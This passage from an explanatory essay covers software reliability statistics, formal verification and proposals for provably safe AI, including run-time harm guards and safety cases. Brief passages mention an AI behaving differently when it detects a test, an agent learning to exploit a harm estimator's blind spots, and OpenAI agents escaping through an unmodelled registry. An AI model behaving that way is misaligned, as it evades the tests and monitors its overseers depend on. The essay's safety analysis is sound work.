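Every entry is 3 or 4.6 divided by the strictest failure rate in its band. For example, a supplier needs 46,000 failure-free demands to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

Engineers who copy the figures should check them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table with 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence, but the figure in the standard is 4.6 million. The lower figure must be a misprint, because 99% confidence can't require fewer hours than 95% confidence, which takes 3 million.

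*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the same formula to the loosest failure rate in each band. It describes a client who wanted to use an operating system for a continuous SIL 3 function and had logs of around 100 million failure-free hours. For 95% confidence, the client needed 30 million hours by the paper's table and 300 million by IEC's. A supplier should therefore state the failure rate it is claiming as well as the SIL.

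IEC attaches conditions to the table. The test demands must have the same distribution as real ones, the runs must be independent with respect to the causes of failure, and there must be an adequate way to detect failures. Suppliers may combine experience from several sites only if every site runs the identical version in similar use. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation*, complained that the annex had not changed since 1997 and that it mixed up two statistical models. IEC has rewritten the annex for a third edition, which reached the final approval stage in June 2026.

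### The next thousand hours

An operator usually cares less about a limit on the failure rate than about whether the system will get through its next period of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out the odds. They assume that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). Their observer knows nothing about the program and starts by giving every value of λ the same weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer multiplies each weight by the chance that this λ would have produced such a record, e^(−λt₀), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over the new weights gives

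∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

with λ running from zero to infinity. After a clean 1,000 hours, the program has even odds of surviving the next 1,000. It has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. For even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to have seen a billion hours already.

Giving every failure rate the same weight is a questionable way to represent ignorance, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, because very high rates then count as much as low ones. Another common choice gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. The chance of survival is then the square root of the earlier expression, or 71% for the second 1,000 hours. Even odds of surviving another billion hours would still require 333 million hours of failure-free testing, so testing can't realistically support the claim under either choice.

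A short test without failures can support a claim about a much longer period if the assessor starts with a strong enough prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who, after a clean test of only 1,000 hours, wants to give the program even odds of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the assessor must already believe before the test that the chance of lasting a million hours is 45.8%. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

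Such a belief might come from the supplier's earlier products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion of it should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its reliability target. "Success" here means that an earlier product actually met its target, which somebody would have had to establish first.

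### Claims that take too long to test

Littlewood and Strigini considered the requirement that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They note that at this rate, a given system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. By the rule of three, establishing this rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

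Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a shortcut, which is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't confirm this independence at such low rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

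There is also good reason to expect that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one version fail will often make another fail too. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than the one in a million found by multiplying their overall failure rates. In a 1986 experiment that Daniels and Tudor describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same tests far more often than independence would predict. A second version still helps, but an assessor can't work out how much from the two failure rates alone.

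Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of putting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

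Good systems can also easily fail a zero-failure test of this kind. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering the 275 million miles without a death, and cars ten times safer would have about a 74% chance. So one death during the test would mean the company had not proved its claim, but it would be poor evidence that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

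### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Most assessors can't defend a complete set of prior weights, one for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000." Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use such a statement without inventing the rest. The assessor considers every set of prior weights that agrees with the statement, updates each one on the test record, and reports the worst result.

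This looks like an impossible search, but Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that it is enough to try one failure probability in each range the assessor has named. Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure then sees 10,000 demands without a failure and wants to know the chance of surviving another 10,000. Let x₁ be a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 and x₂ a higher one. The worst case is the smallest value of

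[0.9(1 − x₁)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)²⁰⁰⁰⁰] / [0.9(1 − x₁)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1(1 − x₂)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰]

The numerator is the chance of 20,000 successes in a row, and the denominator is the chance of the first 10,000. The ratio is smallest, at about 0.36, when x₁ = 1 in 10,000 and x₂ ≈ 1.7 in 10,000.

The worst x₂ is only slightly above the limit because a system that is slightly too unreliable could easily have passed the first 10,000 demands and could still fail during the next 10,000. A much less reliable system would be more dangerous, but it would almost certainly have failed already.

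The record also added very little here. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of surviving 10,000 demands was 0.33. After 10,000 successes it is 0.36. Further successes cannot raise it above 0.37, because the assessor's statement allows the failure probability to be exactly 1 in 10,000, and a system that fails at that rate has only a 0.37 chance of surviving 10,000 demands.

A different assessor might say, "I am 50% sure that this program has no faults at all." After the same 10,000 successes, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10,000 is 0.83. This assessor has said less about ordinary failure rates but has given some weight to perfection, and a perfect program never fails, however long it runs. Belief in perfection has to come from examining the program, since a record of any length is also compatible with a very rare fault.

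A single failure reduces both of these worst cases to zero. The worst prior puts all the favourable belief on a perfect system, which the failure disproves. The remaining belief can fall on a system that nearly always fails, because neither assessor has stated anything that rules this out. Salako and Muhammad defend this result against the complaint that it is too pessimistic, arguing that it correctly reflects what the assessor's stated beliefs cannot exclude. An assessor who finds the result absurd after 9,999 successes and one failure must have some further belief about the system, and should state it and give the evidence for it.

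An assessor who assumes less about the prior needs much more failure-free testing. An assessor who gives every failure probability the same prior weight needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts about this prior: how much weight it puts on failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits these facts, the assessor needs 46,861 demands. About nine-tenths of those are needed only because the assessor no longer assumes the other details of the prior.

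### Does software fail at random?

All these calculations assign the system a failure probability, an idea some engineers reject for software. A valve can corrode or crack unpredictably, but a program that handles an input correctly today will handle it correctly tomorrow if nothing else changes. Daniels and Tudor argue that it is therefore "fundamentally flawed" to treat program runs like coin tosses.

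One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. It works 65,535 times in a row, but on the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. After those 65,535 successes, the rule of three would have put the failure probability below about 1 in 22,000, although the next run was certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed the following day.

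Ladkin and Littlewood had already accepted that software failures are systematic. In their model, the program always gets a given input right or always gets it wrong, and the randomness lies in which input comes next. If a valve controller misreads one particular combination of sensor values, and that combination occurs on 1 demand in 5,000, its probability of failure on demand is 1 in 5,000. Drawing balls from an urn works the same way, since each ball's colour is fixed and only the draw is random.

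This reply works for programs that start each demand from the same state. Such a program may use memory while it handles a demand. Ladkin and Littlewood's example stores a series of temperatures to find out whether a reactor vessel is heating up too fast. But nothing may carry over to the next demand, and the program with the counter breaks this condition. The leap-year program breaks another, that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, because its record doesn't contain a leap day.

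The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor concede that the coin-toss model may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim of the client with 100 million hours. An operating system stores information about what has happened since it started, so one "trial" is all the input it receives between starting up and shutting down. The same sequence of inputs will practically never occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how anyone could show that past and future sequences have the same distribution. It seems fair to conclude that some software has a measurable failure probability, but that most suppliers who point to years of service have not measured it.

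Daniels and Tudor would prefer to rely on strict development standards and mathematical proof. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to meet its requirements. But this is itself a record without failures, and it depends on a narrow definition of failure. It leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, where they themselves say the software correctly followed unsafe requirements.

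In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini respond to critics who want better practices but no numbers. They argue that deciding which practices are good enough requires asking which ones make accidents sufficiently rare, which is a question about probabilities. They also deny having set a universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can claim for software. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

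### When the record does not carry over

Even a properly measured failure probability applies only under particular operating conditions, and people often don't know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The software did not need location data, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of logs would not have revealed this dependence if the signal had always been there.

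The same authors describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that opens when it receives a certain combination of inputs and stops it from performing its safety function. The supplier's logs contain no such episodes, because nobody counts maintenance as normal use. If the combination occasionally turns up at the customer's plant, the software will fail there at a rate nobody could have estimated from the logs, even though the inputs are otherwise the same as before. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 for a similar reason. Its guidance software had flown successfully on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to convert.

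Adding up the hours from short runs can also mislead. A million copies of a program that each run for an hour give the same total hours as one copy that runs for a million hours, but only the long run could reveal a fault that takes a week to build up.

Repeated tests add little evidence if they aren't independent. Suppose an engineer runs 3,000 tests on a program by running the same 100 scenarios 30 times. If the program always responds to a scenario in the same way, the engineer has effectively run only 100 tests. The limit on the failure probability is then 3%, not 0.1%, and even this holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of real use.

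A person or program, which software testers call the test oracle, also has to decide whether each result was correct. If the oracle randomly misses half of all failures, the assessor needs twice as many clean tests for the same limit. But if it cannot recognise a certain kind of failure at all, perhaps because the same misunderstanding went into both the program and the oracle, more tests don't help. A 5% chance that the oracle has such a blind spot is still 5% after a million clean tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed in their review that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, which made the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle more important.

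The inference fails completely against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a program opens a valve wrongly on one input that ordinary use would produce once in a trillion demands. The program will almost certainly pass any random test of practical length, and its failure probability in ordinary use is negligible. But someone who finds that input can make it fail every time. Hired testers may look for such inputs first, but 3,000 failed attacks don't show that the risk of a successful one is below 1 in 1,000, because the next attacker may have a better idea.

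### What happens after a fix

Any change to the software, even one meant to improve it, also ends the record. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed, while the other failed ten times and its engineers fixed the fault each time. Neither has any known faults now, but the second is much more likely to fail in its next 10,000 hours, since a program that has had ten faults probably has more.

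So the engineers can't delete the failure and keep the successes. They could restart the count from zero, but that would discard the evidence that the program was faulty. Salako and Muhammad discuss a 1997 proposal by Littlewood and Wright to keep the whole history, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. For the assessor with equal prior weights, who needed 4,602 demands without a failure, one failure raises the required total to 9,229. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the program has to handle 8,229 more demands without another, compared with 4,602 if the count had restarted.

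Keeping the history is always the stricter choice with these weights, but not with the conservative prior, where the requirement is 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 in total if there is one failure. If the failure came on demand 40,000, keeping the history would leave 12,320 demands to go, and starting again would leave 46,861. Keeping the history assumes that the fix did no harm, and 12,320 demands may not be enough to check that. It is safer to calculate both figures and run the longer test.

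Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a fix could do has no upper limit. A repair that removes a fault causing one failure in 10,000 demands may introduce another that causes one in ten. They see no way to be highly confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time and see no failure from the fix.

Fixing faults one at a time also becomes less effective as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find, and fixing each one improves reliability only a little. In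 data that Edward Adams collected at IBM on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

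## What does a mathematical proof of safety guarantee?

A test record covers only the runs that somebody has tried, and any change to the software puts it in doubt. In formal verification, an engineer writes a model of the system and a specification of what it must never do, then proves mathematically that the model meets the specification. The proof can cover every run the model allows, however long, and leaves no failure rate to estimate. But the proof applies only to the model, and people have repeatedly found faults in verified systems at the boundaries of what was modeled.

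### How a finite proof covers endless runs

Suppose a tank overflows when the level reaches 100 cm. Once a second, a controller reads the level, opens the inlet if it is 90 cm or less, and closes the inlet otherwise. An open inlet raises the level by at most 2 cm a second, and the level can't rise while the inlet is closed. To prove that the tank never overflows, an engineer looks for an invariant, which is a property that holds in every state the system can reach. "The level is at most 92 cm" will do, and proving it takes three checks:

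1. The property holds at the start, because the tank starts empty.
2. No step destroys it. If the level is 90 cm or less, the inlet may open, and a second later the level is at most 92 cm. If the level is between 90 and 92 cm, the inlet closes and the level doesn't rise.
3. The property excludes the harm, because 92 is less than 100.

If the property holds now, it holds a second from now, and so at every second after that. Kang and Kim describe these three checks as the usual form of a safety proof.

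Finding a suitable invariant is often harder than checking it. Suppose the inlet responds to each command one second late. The proof has to establish that the level is below 100 cm, but this condition fails the second check when used as the invariant. It allows a state where the level is 99 cm and the inlet is open, from which the tank could overflow a second later, even though the tank never actually reaches that state. A stronger invariant, that the level is at most 94 cm and the inlet is closed whenever the level is above 92 cm, rules out that state and passes all three checks.

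Now suppose the level sensor sticks at 60 cm. The controller keeps the inlet open, and at full flow the tank overflows 20 seconds after the water passes the 60 cm mark. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption that the reading equals the level is no longer true.

The engineer can weaken the assumptions the proof depends on. Suppose the inlet responds at once, as in the original design, but the sensor reading may be wrong by up to 5 cm. The controller might then open the inlet at a true level of 95 cm, so the level can reach 97 cm but no higher. The same calculation works for any error below 8 cm. The operator can test this assumption with a dipstick, and a disagreement of 8 cm or more would falsify it. With a second sensor, the controller could open the inlet only when both readings are 90 cm or less. The proof would then need only one of the two sensors to be accurate at any moment.

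### Can a good enough search replace a proof?

AI agents have become good at finding ways to break software, but Kang and Kim show that a supplier can't use an agent's unsuccessful search as a general method of proving its product safe. Their result covers any procedure that accepts any program, tries a limited number of attacks on it, and declares it safe if they all fail. Under mild conditions on what counts as a violation, such a procedure will declare infinitely many unsafe programs safe, however good the model that chooses the attacks.

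Suppose the procedure were wrong about only a finite number of unsafe programs. Somebody could then list these in a table for the procedure to check before answering, and the corrected procedure would sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. But Kang and Kim show that a perfect safety test could be used to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The procedure must therefore be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. A better attacker finds more of the existing flaws within the same budget, but failing to find one doesn't establish that there are none.

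This result covers all possible programs, including ones nobody would write. It doesn't measure how often the search would miss a flaw in a real valve controller, and a search that has found such flaws in similar controllers may still be a severe test. The result also doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe, as with the tank. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system from the start so that they can prove it safe. Some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given mathematical theory, and an engineer who has already built one can't find such a proof by searching harder.

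### The four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim's four conditions for relying on a proof concern the proof checker, the mathematical theory, the definition of safety and the match between the model and the deployed system.

The checker is a program and can have bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, relies on a small core called the kernel to decide whether each proof is valid. In 2026 its developers fixed a kernel bug in version 4.32.1 that an OpenAI model had helped find, then three more faults in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had found two ways to prove a contradiction using one of these. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a checker with this fault could accept a proof that a controller is safe even if it never closes the inlet. An engineer can reduce the risk by checking the same proof with an independently written checker.

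The theory must be consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If it proved that the model tank never overflows, but the model did overflow at the millionth step, the theory could also prove the overflow by working through those million steps, so it would be inconsistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency, so consistency has to be assumed. But every proof in the theory relies on this assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for about a century, so it should worry a plant manager least of the four risks.

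The definition of safety may leave out something that matters. The tank proof shows that the level stays below 100 cm, but it doesn't show that the tank never runs dry or that the inlet pipe never leaks.

Finally, the deployed system may be able to do things that the model can't. The stuck sensor is one example. Kang and Kim put the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents in the same category, because the registry the agents used could send requests that the tested model of it left out. They point out that proofs in pure mathematics don't have this problem, since nobody deploys a mathematical function. Many proofs can share the other three conditions, but somebody has to check again for every installation that the model covers everything the system can do.

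### Where verified systems have failed

seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Its developers have a machine-checked proof running from a high-level specification down to the binary code that the processor executes. They also publish what the proof takes for granted: the assembly code, the boot code, the hardware and its interface, and the behaviour of devices that can write directly to memory. An older account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, put the assembly code at about 600 lines. It also assumed that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions.

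A proof's list of assumptions can shrink. The original seL4 proof covered the C source code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the translated code on supported types of processor, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler there. The boot code, assembly code and cache management may still contain faults, and the developers review these parts by hand.

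CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested it and other compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each one with several compilers and comparing the results. They found more than 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. A few of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not then cover. Others arose because its model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. But the researchers found none of the optimisation bugs in CompCert that they found in every other compiler. After repairs, they spent about six years of processor time testing a development version without finding a program that it translated wrongly.

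That last result is a record without failures, but it is much stronger evidence than most such records because the same method had exposed faults in every comparable compiler. It would very probably have exposed similar faults in CompCert's verified parts if they had existed.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked at three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs:

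| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocol | 0 |

They had searched specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and spent more than eight months on the study. One of the bugs could permanently lose data. When a server restarted and could not open its saved state, it proceeded as if none existed, although the operating system might have failed to open the file for another reason.

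CompCert and the distributed systems suggest that proof works very well where engineers apply it. An assessor with limited time should therefore spend most of it looking for failures in the specification and in the unverified code next to the proved part.

### From the model to the machine

Safety proofs for machines that act on the physical world depend on many more assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published on such systems between 2014 and 2024. They reason that if the model has the desired property, and the assumptions hold for this machine in this environment, then the machine has the property too.

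The survey counts an assumption only if some observation could show it to be false. For instance, it counts "the data in operation follow the same distribution as the training data", because an engineer can test for a shift, but not "we assume the environment behaves reasonably". Safety was the most common guarantee, but it often held only if the system started in a particular set of states. Papers frequently left assumptions about sensors and perception vague, and seldom stated their assumptions about neural networks. These gaps are serious because an operator can't monitor an unstated assumption.

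Li and colleagues' implication also leads to a useful bound. If harm can happen only when at least one assumption is false, then

P(harm) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + P(assumption 2 is false) + …

A proof with ten assumptions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a demand, guarantees only that the chance of harm on that demand is at most 1 in 100, even if the assumptions tend to fail together. Supporting the shutdown valve's limit of 1 in 1,000 would take ten assumptions that each fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The engineer still has to establish those rates by testing, though a sensor or a wire is usually easier to test than a whole plant.

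### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to powerful AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests are not enough, partly because an AI may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. Their proposal has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous.

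| Component | Purpose | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the AI's outputs would do to the world | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | None | A complete description of everything people might want |
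| Verifier | Establishes how far the AI meets the specification within the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Realistic designs fall somewhere in between. For example, an AI might help write a model of causes and effects that human experts then audit. The verifier may prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can check the actions the AI proposes.

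Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model may be wrong, and want the guarantee to reflect this. In their simplest example, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A policy proven safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This lower bound drops quickly when a system acts often. If ε is one in a million and the tank controller acts once a second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 50% after eight days.

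They also concede that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. To prevent this, they suggest building systems from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the proposal asks for far more than verification has ever delivered. He compares the proposal with the verification of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even a perfect software proof would leave about 80%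 of the risk.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require detailed measurements of its starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

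*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be correct without being exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. The proof needs a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The tank proof already uses one, since it assumes only that the inlet adds at most 2 cm a second. For viruses, the co-author suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting any sequence that might help a virus enter. This would also reject some useful gene therapies.

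The reply answers the demand for exact simulation well, but the virus check supports a narrower claim than "this DNA is harmless". Dickson had pointed out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, without relying on a virus's own means of entry. The check is also sound only if it never overlooks a protein that can get a virus into a cell, and establishing that takes laboratory evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give a more modest example, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This claim is mostly about a machine, so it is much easier to specify, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

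The co-author also says the programme suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but is a poor fit for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. This resolves some of the disagreement, since chatbots that spread misinformation were among Dickson's main examples.

As a second safeguard, a monitor can compare observations with the world model's predictions while the system runs, and switch control to a simpler backup controller if they differ. The engineer then only has to prove that the backup could recover from any state the advanced controller might reach in the next step or two. This works for a drone that can slow down and land. An irreversible action has to be checked before the system takes it, because the backup can't undo it.

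Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but much less with modelling and specification. Progress on proofs has been very fast. The co-author noted in reply that success rates on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Kang and Kim recount that by October 2026, OpenAI had released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. It is now much more plausible that AI can do the verifier's part of the work. We can't infer from these results whether AI can also write a sound model of a chemical plant, because mathematical theorems don't have to match a real plant.

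### Bounding the probability of harm at run time

In another approach, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a separate program estimates the probability of harm before each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Researchers do not try to prove in advance that the AI is safe in all situations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask when such an estimate can be a true upper bound on the probability of harm, even though nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

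Suppose an agent wants to open a drain, and there are three theories about what is in the pipe. Each theory has a weight, which is its probability given the evidence so far.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm if the drain opens |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 90% | 0.1% |
| Cleaning fluid | 9% | 2% |
| Toxic solvent | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.9%, so a rule that blocks actions with a harm probability above 5% would let the agent go ahead. But if the pipe does contain solvent, the real probability of harm is 60%. The cautious method therefore uses the highest harm estimate from any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.005, the method keeps the solvent theory and the program blocks the action. With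 α = 0.05, it excludes the solvent theory, the highest remaining estimate is 2%, and the program lets the agent open the drain.

The guarantee holds because data produced by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. For example, the chance that the theory's weight ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%. If the true theory starts with weight w, it stays in the plausible set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 20%, this bound is 97.5% for α = 0.005 but only 75% for α = 0.05. Nobody knows w, because nobody knows which theory is true. If none of the theories describes what is in the pipe, there is no guarantee.

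Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simple game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The 1,024 possible theories started with equal weights, so by the formula above, the guarantee disappears once α exceeds about 0.001. The method could be made safe by setting α very low, but the guard then blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. With values near 1, the guard blocked little and the agent often caused an explosion. Values in between gave results roughly as good as those from the simple weighted average, so in this game the method was not clearly better than averaging at combining safety with usefulness.

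The game also shows why a limit on each action isn't enough. One guard knew the true probability of harm and allowed actions up to a cutoff. With a cutoff of 10%, an agent that takes 25 actions at the limit has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. To keep the risk for the whole game below 1%, the cutoff would have to be about 0.04% per action.

Bengio and colleagues list further problems to solve before the method would be practical. Computing the weights exactly usually takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and its approximations can be wrong. An agent might even learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

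### A theorem that comes with a way to refute it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that the program estimating harm might develop goals and bias its answers. It proposes training a predictor on a fixed set of data to estimate how probable statements are, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses these estimates to withhold any answer that seems to raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise that risk by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering.

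Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the limit is 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

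The proof takes a few lines of algebra once C is given, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it does not directly select for dangerous ones. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The example given is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, would take 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

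This figure is meant only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is still misleading about how small R might be, because errors can be correlated, as when separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs. If one predictor in a million wrongly treats some kind of flattery as harmless, and that misconception accounts for all 10,000 errors, then the share is at least one in a million.

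The theorem covers only danger from the predictor's misalignment. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or errors caused by missing data. The safety argument also requires that the guardrail, using the ideal predictor, keep total risk below the threshold. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that could refute one of their central assumptions, that R is small. Researchers would initialise and train many predictors independently, group them by score, and search each group for dangerous ones, especially the groups where training tends to end up. Finding many in one group would refute the assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not prove it true.

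The test would also be hard to carry out. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million predictors in a group are dangerous requires about 3 million random samples from that group, by the rule of three, and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous predictor. R concerns predictors before training, and a randomly initialised network almost never scores as well as a trained one, so simple sampling would hardly ever reach the groups that matter most. The paper suggests using physicists' methods for estimating how common rare states are.

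## How do reviewers look for the weak points in a safety argument?

Proofs, test records and hardware checks each support only part of a safety claim. A safety case combines them into one argument, which can fail even if all the evidence is sound. Reviewers therefore lay out the argument step by step and look for specific reasons to doubt each step, which engineers call defeaters.

### A safety case drawn as a tree

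Until the early 1990s, engineers wrote nearly all safety arguments as ordinary prose. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from a British assessment of university research, describes these arguments as unclear, badly structured and hard to follow. Researchers at the University of York then developed goal structuring notation (GSN), which turns the argument into a diagram. In GSN, claims are called "goals" and evidence "solutions", and a "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. The author can also attach context and assumptions.

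Here is a small example for the shutdown valve, with indentation in place of GSN's boxes and arrows:

- G1, goal: Gas still flows past valve V five seconds after a shutdown signal on no more than 1 in 1,000 signals.
  - C1, context: Dry gas at up to 80 bar, −20 to 60 °C, and a closure test every six months.
  - S1, strategy: Argue separately about the software, the wire and the valve.
    - A1, assumption: Gas can get past only if one of these three fails.
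    - G2, goal: The software sends the closing command within one second of every signal.
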